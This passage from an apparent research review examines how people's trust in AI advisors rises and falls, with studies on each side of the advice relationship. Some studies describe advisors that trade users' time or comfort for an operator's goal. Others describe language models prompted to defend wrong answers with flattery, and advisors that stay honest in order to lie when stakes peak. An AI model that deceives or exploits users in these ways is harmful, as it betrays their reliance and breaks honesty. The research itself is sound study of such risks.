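Guo and Yang predicted each person's trust by combining that person's early ratings with what they had learned from the other 38 participants. The typical error was 0.072 on a scale from 0 to 1, smaller than for two earlier models. For most participants, the estimated weight was larger for failures than for successes. The participants fell into three groups, which Guo and Yang call Bayesian decision makers, oscillators and disbelievers, and an average curve of trust over time would describe none of them well.

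Much of the accuracy of trust estimates probably comes from knowing the person. Srinivasan and Thomason tried to estimate trust from the course of the interaction alone, using 45 sessions to develop their methods and 30 to test them. Their best method's estimates had a correlation of 0.51 with the trust people reported, so they accounted for about a quarter of the variation. The correlation was 0.43 for a recency-weighted record of the AI's successes and 0.35 for the AI's accuracy over the last five problems. No method was good at identifying when trust was very high or very low.

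Recovery may also depend on what went wrong. *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* (Chu and Huang, 2026) cites earlier research on people, which found that repairing trust depended on the type of violation and how the offender responded. If the type of violation matters here too, 36 good trips might restore a driver's trust after a map error, but not after the driver discovers that the system had been saving fuel at their expense. The drone data aren't enough to tell whether this is the case.

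### Beliefs that do not move

In Guo and Yang's model, every outcome changes trust at least slightly, but the trust people report often doesn't change at all. *The Belief Update Gate* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) reanalysed an experiment in which 240 people worked with an AI system on grammar, travel planning and questions about images, for ten rounds each. In every round, participants saw the AI's answer, chose whether to use it, learned whether it was right, and then rated from 0 to 100 how likely the AI was to be right in future.

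Of the 7,200 ratings, 67.3 percent were identical to the one before, and 76.4 percent differed from it by less than five points. The researchers also looked at each person's ten ratings on a task. In 35.5 percent of the cases they could classify, the person was best described as never updating.

Biswas and colleagues compare participants with an ideal learner who uses the same tally as in Guo and Yang's model but weights successes and failures equally. On average, participants' ratings moved about half as far as the ideal learner's (a slope of 0.49), largely because many ratings did not move at all. Among those that did, the slope was 0.95. The typical participant kept the same rating in most rounds and took a full step in a few, rather than taking a half step after every outcome.

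Leaving out all the zeros was bound to raise the slope, so the figure of 0.95 does not show that people are nearly ideal learners once they pay attention. Biswas and colleagues present the figure only as a description.

Participants may also be learning even when their ratings stay flat. Suppose a participant starts at 70 and holds that belief as firmly as if it came from ten earlier rounds, the value the researchers assumed when they couldn't estimate it. The ideal learner would move to 73 after a success or 64 after a failure. By the tenth round, a success would raise the rating by only one or two points, so someone who rounds to the nearest five would often leave the slider where it was.

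Rounding probably doesn't fully explain why some participants never changed their rating in 30 rounds. Their ratings differed from the AI's true accuracy by an average of 30 points at both the start and end of a task, while the other participants reduced their average error from 31 points to 21. The two groups had seen equally surprising outcomes. Neither low familiarity with AI, a dislike of effortful thinking, nor a general tendency to trust automation explained why some participants' ratings stayed the same.

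The further an outcome was from what a participant expected, the more likely the participant was to change their rating. After allowing for this surprise, the odds of a change were still 12 percent lower when the AI had been right than when it had been wrong. This fits the idea that failures affect ratings more than successes do, though a participant whose rating is already close to 100 also has little room to raise it.

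A trusting user has a good chance of noticing a self-interested advisor's rare failure because it is surprising. But a user whose belief about the advisor doesn't change will treat the tenth piece of slanted advice much like the first.

### Erosion without feedback

Participants in Biswas and colleagues' study saw after every round whether the AI had been right. *When AI Persuades* (Fan, Zhang and Yuan, 2026) describes no such feedback, so its participants were more like the car owner who can't tell whether a repair was needed.

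The study's 205 participants each saw 40 exam-style questions with an answer and an explanation by a language model. Ten of the answers were right and 30 were wrong. The researchers had instructed the model to defend the wrong answers with techniques such as citing statistics or flattering the reader. Participants rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 7.

Average trust fell from 4.9 at the beginning of the session to 4.5 near the end. In the researchers' statistical model, trust fell by 0.005 points per question, or only 0.2 points over the whole session. Both declines are small given that the advisor was wrong three times out of four. Tiredness could also have caused some of the decline, since no group saw only correct answers for comparison.

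Participants mostly judged each explanation on its own. They trusted correct answers 0.37 points more than wrong ones, and whether the previous answer had been right made almost no difference. For about 65 percent of answers, participants said they had relied on the explanation, and in those cases they trusted wrong answers almost as much as right ones (4.53 versus 4.59). The gap was much wider when they relied on what they already knew (4.47 for wrong answers versus 5.76 for right ones). On the hardest questions, they trusted wrong answers slightly more than right ones.

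Fan and colleagues also report that trust fell from 4.1 after one detected attack to about 2 after ten in a row, and recovered to 5.8 after ten harmless answers in a row. These numbers are less informative than they look because the researchers counted an attack as detected whenever a participant gave a trust rating of 1 to 3, and as undetected when the rating was 5 to 7. Someone who has just given ten low ratings will probably give another, whether or not they have learned anything about the advisor. The streaks may therefore mainly separate sceptical participants from trusting ones.

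Participants' general attitude to AI changed little between surveys taken before and after the session. The most common drop in trust was from "somewhat trust" to "neutral", reported by 10.1 percent of participants, while 10.9 percent moved from "neutral" to "somewhat trust". Jones and colleagues had likewise found that a language model that was always wrong kept its influence when users never saw the right answers.

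### Why users keep following an advisor they trust less

Reliance may not fall even when trust does. In Lee and See's account, trust guides reliance but doesn't completely determine it. A user's beliefs about a system shape their attitude to it, which shapes what they intend to do, and they act on that intention only if circumstances allow.

Confidence in one's own judgement is one such circumstance. Suppose trust is the user's estimate of how often the advice is right. The user whose trust dropped from 0.92 to 0.75 still has reason to follow the advice if they expect to be right only 60 percent of the time alone, so the drop doesn't change their behaviour. Another user with the same experience and the same level of trust would stop following the advice if they expected to be right 80 percent of the time alone. An advisor can therefore disappoint unconfident users repeatedly before any of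 them stops following its advice, and asking them about their trust would reveal the damage long before their behaviour did.

Workload also affects reliance. The drone pilots could see either the flight controls or the pictures, but not both at once, so checking a warning meant looking away from the controls. A pilot may accept a doubtful warning, or a doubtful all-clear, because checking it would take too much attention from flying. Lee and See add that operators can also leave a system they trust unused because they don't have time to switch it on or don't find it worth the effort.

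Misuse is relying on automation when it doesn't deserve trust, and disuse is rejecting automation that would help. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* misused automation when they relied on a malfunctioning navigation system and let the ship drift off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Disuse occurred in some paper mills, where operators rejected automated controllers.

### Giving up on good advice

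Disuse after visible mistakes became its own research topic in 2015, when Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey named it algorithm aversion. Their participants could bet on forecasts from a statistical model or from a person. Those who had seen the model make forecasts, and therefore mistakes, were less willing to bet on it than those who had not, even if they had also seen it outperform the person.

In 2019, however, Logg, Minson and Moore reported that people gave the same advice more weight when they thought it came from an algorithm, which they called algorithm appreciation. The two findings can be reconciled, because people in the later experiments generally judged the advice without seeing it fail. People may start with a good opinion of algorithms and lose it quickly after seeing them fail. In the advisor-guesser game, people also complied more with biased programs than with biased humans,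 but they learned the right answer only at the end.

Low trust in a particular algorithm leads people to reject some of its good advice. In Srinivasan and Thomason's study, doctors whose first diagnosis was wrong rejected the assistant's correct one 68 percent of the time when their trust was low, compared with 40 percent otherwise.

Doctors in that study always saw afterwards whether the assistant had been right, so they could regain trust in it even after ignoring its advice. Outside the laboratory, the hot stove effect may prevent that recovery. To an observer, the effect would look the same as algorithm aversion, which is a reaction to the advisor being a machine, but it would happen with any advisor.

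### Adjusting the advice to the user's trust

Srinivasan and Thomason tested whether an AI assistant could reduce both kinds of error by responding to the user's trust. Besides the doctors, they recruited lay participants, who answered science questions. On each problem, participants gave their own answer, saw the assistant's answer and stated confidence, made a final choice, and then learned the right answer. They rated their trust from 0 to 10.

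Trust predicted reliance well on average. When the researchers grouped the disagreements by the participant's latest trust rating, the correlation between trust and switching to the assistant's answer was between 0.80 and 0.95. Grouping removes most of the variation between individuals, so trust must predict a single user's next decision less well. People who are generally sceptical of AI may also report low trust and reject advice without one causing the other.

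The researchers then had the assistant add an explanation in favour of its answer when a participant's trust was 4 or lower. Participants then wrongly rejected its advice 13 to 31 percent less often, depending on the task and on whether the assistant overstated its confidence. When trust was above 8, the assistant gave reasons why its answer might be wrong, and participants accepted 10 to 23 percent fewer wrong answers. Making trusting users wait ten seconds before deciding also helped, but it didn't help to show distrustful users a false message that the AI was thinking.

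The timing of explanations and warnings mattered. Doctors who saw supporting explanations with every diagnosis made worse decisions than doctors who saw none. Srinivasan and Thomason attribute the weaker results from constant warnings to lay participants paying less attention to them.

They repeated the test with a small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, and 30 people in each group:

| When trust was | Share of answers | Ordinary assistant | Adaptive assistant |
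|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Correct advice rejected | 65.1% | 44.4% |
| High | Wrong advice accepted | 56.4% | 42.4% |
| Low or high | Final decisions that were right | 58.4% | 67.8% |

All of this required users to report their trust after every problem, and an assistant that would undermine its own advice. A self-interested advisor has a reason to reassure users when their trust drops, but not to undermine its advice when their trust is high. Srinivasan and Thomason warn against using models of trust to manipulate people, and ask developers to tell users that the assistant is tracking their trust.

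### Language models as users

Software increasingly takes advice from other software, and a program could in principle track an adviser's record better than a person. Chu and Huang tested seven language models on 324 written scenarios, each with three consecutive decisions about an imperfect partner. A model might have to follow one adviser or another, pay to check their work, help them improve, or do the job itself. Every scenario stated the costs and the rules governing the partner's reliability, so the researchers could calculate the best choice at each step.

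OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol made the best choice at all three steps in 96.9 percent of scenarios, while the weakest model, Qwen3.8 27B, did so in 56.5 percent. Most models detected changes in the evidence but didn't respond well to them. In one scenario, the cheapest policy was to keep a basic contract if the partner succeeded and switch to one with performance incentives if it failed. Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 chose the incentive contract after a success and an even more protective one after a failure. They were right to choose more protection after a failure than after a success, but they chose too much in both cases.

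Six of the seven models also paid for checks they didn't need. In 32 scenarios where checking a partner wasn't worth the fee, Claude Sonnet 5 checked 29 times and Gemini 3.8 Flash 26 times. In one of these scenarios, a check costing 0.30 reduced expected later losses by only 0.046. More than half of the unnecessary checks couldn't have improved any later decision.

The same models often failed to learn from ordinary work. In one scenario, a model could book the routes of two advisers at once, at an expected cost of 1.837, or follow just one adviser for 1.860. Booking both has a slightly lower immediate cost, but it reveals only whether at least one route worked. Following one adviser shows whether that adviser is any good, which reduces the expected cost of the whole task from 9.282 to 8.681. Across 15 scenarios of this kind, GPT-5.6 Sol always chose the informative option, Claude Sonnet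 5 chose it once, and Claude Haiku 4.5 never did.

Sonnet was willing to pay for information when it came as an audit. Seven of these workflows had a second version in which the model could buy the same kind of information that way, and it did so all seven times. In the original versions, where the information was a by-product of choosing whom to follow, Sonnet passed it up all seven times. A user with this habit would check an advisor's credentials carefully but arrange the work in a way that never revealed how good the advice was.

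More accurate beliefs did not consistently improve decisions. When the researchers gave the models the exact probabilities for the partner's reliability in 24 scenarios, GPT-6 Luna corrected four of its six errors but made three new ones.

These models were given the rules, and their partners failed mostly by being unreliable. Real advisors don't publish the rules behind their advice, so a model would have to infer a hidden interest. Chu and Huang cite work by Wu and colleagues in which language models took a speaker's motives into account in controlled tasks, but less consistently when reading realistic advertising.

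## Advisors that give up some self-interest to keep being followed

A self-interested advisor can reach its own goal only through users' choices, so it is worse off when they stop following it. Suppose the fuel-saving system recommends road 1 to a driver who would otherwise take road 3. If the driver follows, the system saves 4 litres that day, but the slow trip makes the driver less likely to follow later recommendations. Suppose also that each later recommendation the driver follows is worth 1.5 litres to the system. If the game continues with probability 0.96 after every round, the system can expect 24 more rounds, and an 11-percentage-point drop in the driver's acceptance rate for the rest of the game would cancel the 4-litre saving. The drop needed is only 3 points if the continuation probability is 0.99, but 67 points if it is 0.8.

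Azaria and colleagues designed an advisor around the trade-off between serving its own interests and keeping users following its advice. They write that most earlier work on recommender systems had not modelled how users react to recommendations over time. One exception planned for future interactions but did not consider that a bad recommendation changes how the user sees the next one.

### Choosing how selfish to be

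An ideal advisor would work out, for every possible history of advice and choices, which recommendation leads to the lowest fuel use over the whole game. Azaria and colleagues could not solve that problem exactly, because the number of histories grows with every round and traffic varies continuously. Instead, their advisor recommends the road with the lowest weighted sum of time and fuel, by the formula described earlier, and uses the same selfishness weight w in every round and with every driver. The weight sets how much of the driver's time the advisor will trade for fuel. With averages of 68 minutes and 5.6 litres, an advisor with w = 0.29 will add up to 5 minutes to the driver's trip to save a litre, and one with w = 0.58 will add up to 17.

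To find the best weight, w, the researchers simulated drivers who learn from their trips. They tried every w from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01, with 10,000 simulated drivers for each, and kept the value with the lowest average fuel use. The drivers' time mattered in this search only because slow trips made them less likely to follow the advice.

The best weight on self-interest therefore depends on how forgiving the simulated drivers are. It was 0.29 with epsilon-greedy drivers and 0.58 with drivers who use hyperbolic memory and the softmax rule. Epsilon-greedy drivers abandon an advisor that is even slightly worse than the best road, so the weight has to be low enough that the advisor still recommends road 3 on an average day. Softmax drivers are more tolerant, so the weight can be higher. An operator who chooses the weight this way will give worse advice to users it believes are forgiving.

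### Which memory fits people best

To choose a user model, Azaria and colleagues collected 2,250 rounds from 90 people who received fuel-saving advice, time-saving advice or no advice. They fitted four models that differ in how the driver remembers past trips but all use the softmax formula to model the driver's choices. They scored each model by its negative log-likelihood on data held back from the fitting, where a lower score is better.

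| Driver's memory of past trips | Fitted parameters | Score | Average probability given to the road taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperbolic | 2 | 169.4 | 47% |
| Exponential smoothing | 2 | 172.2 | 47% |
| Simple average | 1 | 178.5 | 45% |
| Last seven rounds | 1 | 186.9 | 44% |

The last column converts the scores into a geometric average, assuming that each score covers a tenth of the data, or 225 rounds. All four models do much better than the 25 percent expected from guessing, but their results are close, so the evidence for hyperbolic memory over exponential smoothing is weak. It is clearer that a model in which drivers forget everything older than seven rounds describes people poorly.

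The comparison doesn't include an epsilon-greedy model, which Azaria and colleagues tested indirectly by checking whether an advisor designed for epsilon-greedy drivers did worse with real people.

### A month of commuting

For the main experiment, the researchers recruited Americans through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. The 2012 paper reports 375 participants across all its route studies, while the longer version reports 123. Participants received 12 cents plus a bonus of 5 to 50 cents, with larger bonuses for shorter average travel times. They had to pass a quiz on the rules. The researchers told participants that the agent's goal differed from their own and that another round would follow with probability 0.96. Everyone in the original study actually played 25 rounds, but they didn't know this in advance. Throughout, the screen showed participants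 the advice they had received, their choices and their travel times from earlier rounds, so they didn't have to rely on memory.

Participants received advice from one of five advisors or no advice. One advisor, the short-sighted planner, had no fixed weight and instead used the driver's history to estimate which recommendation would save the most fuel. To simplify the estimate, it assumed that its advice would be random from the next day on.

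| Advisor | w | Fuel per trip (litres) | Time per trip (minutes) | Acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 6.20 | 64.0 | – |
| Serves the driver only | 0 | 6.44 | 56.6 | 63.6% |
| Designed for epsilon-greedy drivers | 0.29 | 5.76 | 56.6 | 70.8% |
| Short-sighted planner | – | 5.35 | 67.1 | 52.2% |
| Designed for hyperbolic drivers | 0.58 | 5.08 | 64.8 | 52.6% |
| Saves fuel only | 1 | 5.88 | 64.3 | 31.0% |

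The advisor that gave up some self-interest (w = 0.58) saved 1.12 litres of fuel per trip compared with no advice, three and a half times the 0.32 litres saved by the fully selfish advisor. Drivers used significantly less fuel with it than with every other advisor. It also did better with people than in the simulations, where hyperbolic drivers had averaged 5.52 litres.

Azaria and colleagues describe two consecutive rounds with the w = 0.58 advisor. In the first, it recommended a road that used 4.19 litres and took 18 minutes instead of one that used 3 litres and took 43 minutes. In the second, it recommended a road that used only 1.6 litres and took 31 minutes. The driver accepted both recommendations. The advisor applied the same formula both times, although the sequence looks like a favour followed by a request. Its first choice used 1.19 litres more and saved the driver 25 minutes, or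 21 minutes per litre, which is above its limit of 17. An advisor that behaved well in order to exploit the driver later would have to change its weight during the game.

### Is 31 percent more than coincidence?

Drivers accepted purely fuel-saving advice 31.0 percent of the time. The group without advice is a better baseline for this figure than the 25 percent expected from random choices. Its members averaged 64 minutes and 6.20 litres, so they must have taken roads 1 and 2, which use the least fuel, on between 12 and 47 percent of trips. If fuel use varies independently from road to road, a purely fuel-saving advisor recommends one of those two roads on more than nine days out of ten. Drivers who chose roads as this group did and ignored the advice would match it on roughly 9 to 23 percent of days.

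So the fully selfish advisor probably still had some influence after users had been warned about its goal and experienced its advice. The lower fuel use in that group also suggests this. Some of this influence may come from early rounds, when drivers were still learning.

### "Too good to be true"

Drivers followed the advisor with w = 0.29 more often than the one that always recommended the fastest road (70.8 percent of the time versus 63.6 percent). Azaria and colleagues suggest that the perfect advice may have seemed too good to be true. Participants had been told that the agent's goal differed from theirs, so a run of fast trips could have looked suspicious. The researchers did not test this explanation, for example by asking participants what they thought of the advisor or by not warning some of them about its goal.

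If travel times and fuel use vary independently, the selfless advisor recommends road 3 on about 70 percent of days, while the advisor with w = 0.29 recommends it on only about 35 percent. Drivers who simply liked road 3 would therefore match the selfless advisor more often by coincidence, which makes the result more puzzling.

A less psychological explanation is that drivers who follow the selfless advisor soon find that road 3 is fast and may start taking it every day. They would then reject the advice on the three days in ten when another road is faster. Drivers whose advice changes more from day to day don't learn such a simple habit. Chance can't be ruled out either, because neither version of the paper gives the size of the groups or a margin of error for the acceptance rates.

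The pattern did not clearly recur in the 2012 paper, where new participants faced new roads and the weights were recalculated for each of two settings. Travel time and fuel use were unrelated in one setting and linked by a transport engineering model in the other.

| Time and fuel | w | Fuel (litres) | Time (minutes) | Acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated | 0.33 | 4.05 | 50.0 | 67.0% |
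| Unrelated | 0.66 | 3.86 | 55.5 | 41.9% |
| Linked | 0.26 | 7.42 | 71.0 | 63.0% |
| Linked | 0.68 | 7.24 | 73.6 | 37.3% |

The more selfish advisor again saved more fuel, but only by 5 and 2 percent, compared with 12 percent on the original roads. These tests did not include a selfless advisor or a fully selfish one. For commuting, the finding that a partly selfish advisor beats a fully selfish one therefore comes from a single set of roads.

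### What a longer relationship changes

An acceptance rate of 52.6 percent might be too low to sustain for years. Azaria and colleagues reply that an advisor expecting a longer relationship would choose a lower weight, because the driver's satisfaction would affect more future rounds. They did not simulate longer games, but their prediction is plausible. In a one-round game the best weight is 1, because the advisor has no later acceptance to protect. In a 25-round game, many recommendations still reach drivers who haven't learned much about the advisor, but as the game gets longer, most reach drivers who have.

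How far a longer horizon lowers the weight on self-interest depends on how long users remember. If a bad trip stops affecting a driver after ten rounds, the advisor loses no more from it in a ten-year relationship than in a one-month one. A very long horizon then moves the weight towards the value that works best with experienced users, and there is no reason to expect that value to be zero. Drivers with the selfless advisor used 6.44 litres per trip, more than drivers with no advisor, so an operator who cares only about fuel would do better with no advisor than with a selfless one.

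The advisor's calculation would change more if users could leave. A driver who uninstalls the app after a bad week ends all its later chances to influence their choices. Participants could ignore the advice but not turn it off, and they had only one advisor. In 2012, Azaria and colleagues planned to study users who could turn the advice off or hear from rival advisors, but the longer paper doesn't include such a test.

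### What the driver gets out of it

Whether a partly selfish advisor harms the user depends on what it is compared with. With w = 0.58, drivers took 64.8 minutes per trip, less than a minute longer than drivers without advice but 8.2 minutes longer than drivers with the selfless advisor. Over 25 trips, the 8.2 minutes add up to about three and a half hours.

The advisor can save fuel without slowing drivers down because it knows each day's conditions and they don't. The weight w determines how the benefit of this knowledge is divided between the advisor and the drivers. With w = 0.29, drivers saved 7.4 minutes compared with no advice, and the advisor saved 0.44 litres of fuel. With w = 0.58, the advisor took nearly all of the benefit. The short-sighted planner took even more, leaving its drivers 3 minutes worse off than with no advice.

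Drivers without advice are also a weak baseline after only 25 rounds. They averaged 64 minutes because they were still trying out the roads, while always taking road 3 would average 52. A commuter who has found road 3 and then starts following an advisor with w = 0.58 would probably lose much more than a minute a day.

### The climate-control experiment

In a second experiment, Azaria and colleagues found a clearer disadvantage to users. In each of 25 rounds, 272 participants saw how hot an imaginary car was and what power level, from 1 to 10, the advisor recommended for its air conditioning. They then chose a level and learned their comfort level and their score, which was twice the comfort minus the power used. The advisor's only goal was to save power.

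Users can follow this kind of advice partway, by choosing a level near the recommended one. The researchers' model of them contains an explicit measure of trust:

trust = 1 / (1 + exp(−(N − F)))

F is the user's remembered cost from rounds in which they followed the advice, and N is their remembered cost from rounds in which they didn't. Recent rounds count more in both. Trust is 0.5 if F and N are equal, 0.88 if F is 2 points lower than N, and 0.12 if F is 2 points higher. When trust is higher, the modelled user's choice depends more on how far each power level is from the advice.

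The best version of this model also let users learn how comfortable each level would feel, and scored 677.3 (lower is better). The model from the commuting game scored 863.8, the worst of the seven tested. It treats each power level and the advice as separate options, and ignores the heat and the order of the levels. A user model that works for one kind of advice may therefore fail for another.

| Advisor | Participants | Average power level | User's score | Exact acceptance |
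|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57 | 5.20 | 12.29 | – |
| Serves the user only | 58 | 5.20 | 12.67 | 36.7% |
| Full planner | 55 | 4.36 | 11.65 | 33.8% |
| Fixed weight | 55 | 3.95 | 11.02 | 34.5% |
| Always recommends level 1 | 47 | 4.44 | 11.26 | 19.5% |

The advisor with a fixed weight reduced power use by 24 percent compared with no advice, while the fully selfish advisor, which always recommended the lowest level, reduced it by 15 percent. But users of the fixed-weight advisor had the lowest scores, 10 percent below those without an advisor and slightly below those with the fully selfish one. Users protected themselves from extreme advice by ignoring most of it, but they followed moderate advice more often, which lowered their scores more. In the commuting game, drivers were also half a minute slower with w = 0.58 than with the fully selfish advisor, though that difference is too small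 to mean much.

A high acceptance rate is not evidence that an advisor serves its users. The fixed-weight advisor's rate was 34.5 percent, almost as high as the selfless advisor's 36.7 percent, but its users scored 1.65 points lower.

This game had few enough states for the full planner to solve a simplified version of the whole problem, but the planner saved less power than the fixed-weight advisor. Azaria and colleagues suspect that the planner relied too heavily on an imperfect model of the user, whereas the fixed-weight advisor used the model only as a guide.

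### In a real car, the fixed weight did poorly

Members of the same group later applied the idea to climate control in a Chevrolet Volt, which can run on battery power. *Advice Provision for Energy Saving in Automobile Climate-Control System* (Azaria, Rosenfeld and colleagues, 2015) found that drivers saved energy with an advisor designed to keep them comfortable while using as little power as possible. *Adaptive Advice in Automobile Climate Control Systems* (Rosenfeld, Azaria and colleagues, 2015) then tested repeated advice on 45 people. Each sat in the parked car for three ten-minute sessions, in a garage at 35 to 37 degrees. A button showed how much energy the advisor's settings would save. Pressing it applied the settings, and the driver then had ten seconds to reject them.

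One group of drivers had no advice, one had a fixed-weight advisor, and one had a planner that accounted for how often the driver had accepted its advice so far. Drivers with the planner used 33 percent less energy than those without advice. Drivers with the fixed-weight advisor used 5 percent less, a difference that could have been due to chance.

The fixed-weight advisor's recommendations would have cut energy use by 33.7 percent on average, compared with 23.1 percent for the planner's. Drivers tried 67 percent of the fixed-weight advisor's recommendations in the first session, 65 percent in the second and 59 percent in the third. They tried 82 to 85 percent of the planner's in each session. Overall, drivers accepted 32 of the fixed-weight advisor's 92 recommendations and 44 of the planner's 91. Rosenfeld and colleagues conclude that the fixed-weight advisor's aggressive recommendations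 were probably why some drivers stopped trying its advice.

The researchers had seen a similar contrast in data from 38 other drivers. An advisor that asked for average savings of 17 percent kept an acceptance rate between 41 and 49 percent over three sessions, while the rate for one that asked for 37 percent fell from 57 to 10 percent.

This is a weak test of the original method because the researchers had to change it. The formula uses the burden each recommendation places on the user, which is easy to measure in minutes but not in comfort, so they replaced it with the predicted probability that the driver would accept. Each group also had only 15 people, and the planner and the fixed-weight advisor differed in more than how much self-interest they gave up. Still, an operator that wants to balance its interests against the user's has to estimate the user's interests correctly, and an error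 can make the advisor so selfish that the operator itself does worse.

Azaria and colleagues warn that a user might feel manipulated by an advisor that openly changed its weight according to that user's acceptance rate.

### Human advisors who hold back

Human advisors often find this balance without any simulation. In *Fool Me Once*, Cooper, Hamman and Weber (2020) had 690 participants at Florida State University play an investment game in groups of five investors and one advisor. Investors who stayed out earned 7 points. Those who invested each earned the number of people investing plus the quality of the investment, a whole number from 0 to 5 that they didn't know in advance. The advisor saw an estimate of the quality, which was right 80 percent of the time in most versions of the game, and then recommended investing or not.

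The advisor earned 10 points if all five invested and 2 otherwise, except at quality 0, when it earned 10 only if no one invested. The conflict was sharpest at quality 1. If everyone invested, the advisor earned 10 points but each investor earned 6, one fewer than by not investing. The investors saw the true quality after each round.

Groups played 10 rounds without advice and 20 with it. In the four main versions of the game, only 12 of the 84 advisors consistently gave the most self-serving advice, recommending investment whenever their estimate was 1 or more. Another 24 recommended it only when their estimate was at least 2, and 20 required 3 or higher. The remaining 28 followed no clear rule. In groups that had seldom invested before the advice began, advisors who required at least 2 earned significantly more in the last ten rounds than either the more selfish or the more cautious advisors.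 The more cautious advisors earned less because they passed up investments that would have benefited them.

After an advisor gave bad advice by recommending an investment of quality 0 or 1, an estimated 0.7 fewer of the five investors followed each of the advisor's next two recommendations to invest. The effect on the third was smaller and not statistically significant. Each advisor then spent another 20 rounds with new investors, who could see a summary of the advisor's previous results. Advisors with no bad recommendations on their record persuaded an average of 4.1 investors, compared with 2.9 for those with two or more.

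Advisors chose their own rules, so successful ones may have differed in other ways. To check, Cooper and colleagues gave 16 groups an automated advisor that always used the most self-serving rule. Investors knew that the advice followed a fixed rule but not which one. They followed it 67 percent of the time, compared with 80 percent for human advisors in the basic version. The automated advisor earned no more than human advisors did. Investors averaged 6.91 points with the automated advisor and 7.17 with human advisors, whose advice was more restrained, compared with the 7 they could have had by never investing.

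Some of the lower compliance may be a reaction to automation, since the investors knew that a program had replaced the advisor's judgement. The human advisors' restraint is also not necessarily strategic. In a version where advisors could also report their estimate, 86 percent of the reports in the first 20 rounds of advice were truthful, although exaggerating could have helped the advisors. Cooper and colleagues point out that this also fits research showing that many people dislike lying. An AI advisor has no reluctance to lie unless its developers build it in.

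The game also differs from a driver's situation because an investor needs others to invest too, so a recommendation is partly a signal about what the rest of the group will do. When Cooper and colleagues showed investors the same estimate as the advisor, an average of 4.00 of the five investors still followed a recommendation to invest, compared with 4.01 when only the advisor saw the estimate. People followed advice that told them nothing new about the investment because they expected the others to follow it. A user deciding alone doesn't have this reason to keep following, and might punish bad advice for longer than these investors did.

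## Advisors that build trust and then exploit it

An advisor with a fixed selfishness weight makes the same compromise every day, so past experience is a fair guide to its next recommendation. But an advisor could be completely honest until one recommendation matters far more than the others, and then lie.

Sobel's *A Theory of Credibility* (1985) models a user who doesn't know whether the advisor is a friend, who tells the truth, or an enemy, who wants the opposite of what the user wants. An enemy gains little by lying to a user who has stopped listening, so it can benefit from giving accurate and valuable information for a while and then using the resulting credibility to deceive the user.

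### When lying pays

Suppose the answer to a question is either 0 or 1, with equal probability. The advisor knows the answer and sends the user a message. The user picks any number from 0 to 1, learns the answer, and loses the stake multiplied by the squared distance between the number and the answer. An enemy advisor gains whatever the user loses.

Under this rule, a user who thinks a message has a 20 percent chance of being false should pick a number 0.2 away from it. The user then loses 0.04 of the stake if the message is true and 0.64 if it is false. After one lie, the user knows that the advisor is an enemy, so they ignore its messages, pick 0.5 and lose a quarter of each later stake.

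Now suppose there are two periods, with stakes of 1 and 5, and an 80 percent chance that the advisor is a friend. If the user expects even enemies to be honest at first, an enemy who lies immediately gains 1 in the first period and a quarter of 5 in the second, for a total of 2.25. An enemy who waits gains nothing in the first period and 5 × 0.64 = 3.2 in the second, so waiting is better for the enemy. If the second stake were only 2, lying immediately would be better, because it would gain 1.5 and waiting would gain 1.28.

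| Second stake, if the first is 1 | Chance that an enemy lies immediately |
|---|---|
| 0.8 or less | 100% |
| 1 | 83% |
| 1.5 | 49% |
| 2 | 23% |
| 2.6 or more | 0% |

In the middle rows, the enemy has to be unpredictable. If the user were sure that enemies lie immediately, they would take an honest first message as proof that the advisor is a friend, so an enemy would do better to send one.

With a second stake of 5, friends and enemies behave alike in the first period, so honesty then is no evidence of friendship. The user understands this and still thinks there is a 20 percent chance that the advisor is an enemy. The enemy profits only because the user was fairly trusting to begin with. If the user started at even odds and expected an enemy always to wait, the enemy would gain nothing by waiting, because the user would pick 0.5 in the second period anyway.

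An enemy's wish to stay credible can also benefit the user. *Reputation Pays* (Salonen and Wiberg, 1987) gives an example with five periods and equal stakes. In each period, a board appoints either a safe candidate, worth 0.5 to it, or a more capable one, worth 1 if they follow the board's preferred policy and 0 otherwise. The board thinks the capable candidate has only a one in three chance of sharing its goals, so for a single period it would choose the safe one.

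Over five periods, the board does better to start with the capable candidate. Even a capable candidate whose goals are opposed to the board's behaves well for three periods to keep the job, has a 50 percent chance of misbehaving in the fourth, and always misbehaves in the fifth. The board can expect a total payoff of about 4.2, compared with 2.5 from the safe candidate. It benefits from not knowing the candidate's goals, because it would never appoint a known opponent.

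### Honest until the fifth period

*An Experiment on Deception, Reputation and Trust* (Ettinger and Jehiel, 2016) introduces a laboratory version of Sobel's problem with a story from the Second World War. German counter-intelligence captured radio transmitters from a Soviet spy network and kept using them to send Moscow accurate reports, presumably to preserve its trust for a decisive moment. The plan didn't quite succeed, because the network's captured leader warned Moscow.

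Their participants, mostly students in Paris, played the number game described above for 20 periods with the same partner. The fifth period counted five times as much as any other. In the standard version, 20 percent of advisors were machines that always told the truth. The rest were people who earned more the further the user's choice was from the right answer. These human advisors had to send 9, 10 or 11 false messages over the 20 periods and could choose when. Users learned after each period whether the message had been true. They knew what share of advisors were machines and that human advisors lied about half the time overall, but not what those advisors were paid for.

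In 28 percent of games, human advisors told the truth four times and then lied in the fifth period. Lying at random half the time would have produced that sequence in 3 percent of games. Advisors who waited until the fifth period to lie earned an average of 361 points over the first five periods, compared with 292 for those who lied earlier.

Users whose advisor had told the truth for four periods should have become much more careful in the fifth. Human advisors who waited until then to tell their first lie made up 22 percent of all advisors, slightly more than the machines, so the fifth message from an advisor who had not yet lied was more likely to be false than true. Yet users stayed only about 0.285 away from the message on average, as if the chance of a lie were 28.5 percent. Of the users who had seen four true messages, 57 percent kept trusting the advisor more through the fifth period.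 Only 24 percent grew more trusting up to the fourth period and then became cautious. The cautious group could expect to earn about 80 points more over the five periods.

Ettinger and Jehiel also compared several versions of the game with what would happen if everyone reasoned perfectly and expected others to do the same:

| Version | Waited until period 5 to lie | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 28% | 14% |
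| 10 percent machines | 25% | 7.5% |
| Period 5 counts ten times as much | 19% | 18% |
| Users know the advisors' goal | 19% | 14% |
| Game ends after period 5 | 5% | 14% |

In the experiment, waiting became slightly less common when the stake was higher. The theory predicts the opposite, so the third row supports it less than it appears to.

### Coarse reasoning

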